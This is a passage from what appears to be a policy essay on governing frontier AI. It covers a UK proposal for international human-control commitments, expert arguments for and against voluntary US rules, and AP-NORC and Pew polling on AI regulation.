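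Britain has relied on voluntary access too, but its government now wants firmer commitments. On 30 November, Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham plans to pursue it during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The proposal addresses the risks that American rules handle worst, but so far it creates no duties.

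### Who thinks the rules are enough?

Few experts who favour the present approach call it complete. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, says the September White House accord is in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but leaves important questions unanswered. The accord might not stay voluntary, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has considered giving it legal force.

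Others think governments don't yet know enough to write good rules. The Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (March 2026) argues that the analytical foundations for governing AI, even a shared vocabulary, don't exist. Disputes over what counts as "loss of control" or a "serious incident" support this. This is a good argument against putting detailed technical standards in a statute, but a weaker one against reporting duties, which would supply some of the missing knowledge. For this reason, Winter and Bullock recommend reporting rules, powers to gather information and protection for whistleblowers, which they think governments can adopt without greatly hindering innovation.

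Critics of the present rules mostly object to relying on developers' goodwill. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, says self-regulation isn't enough and wants developers' decisions to serve the public interest. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress has to act alongside the states because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens. These positions are compatible, as long as a federal law doesn't remove state protections before its own take effect.

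In an AP-NORC poll from early October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. "Too fast" was the majority view in both main parties (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). But respondents may have been thinking of jobs, electricity or inequality, so the poll doesn't measure support for any particular frontier safety rule.

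In an older survey, from 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 1,013 American AI experts and a separate sample of the public more directly about regulation. Among the experts, 56% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, as did 58% of the public. The experts were far more optimistic than the public about AI's benefits, so general hostility to the technology can't explain their wish for regulation. Pew asked before Trump revoked Biden's order and before any state frontier law took effect, and the question covered all AI, so the results can't show what the same experts would think of the current rules.
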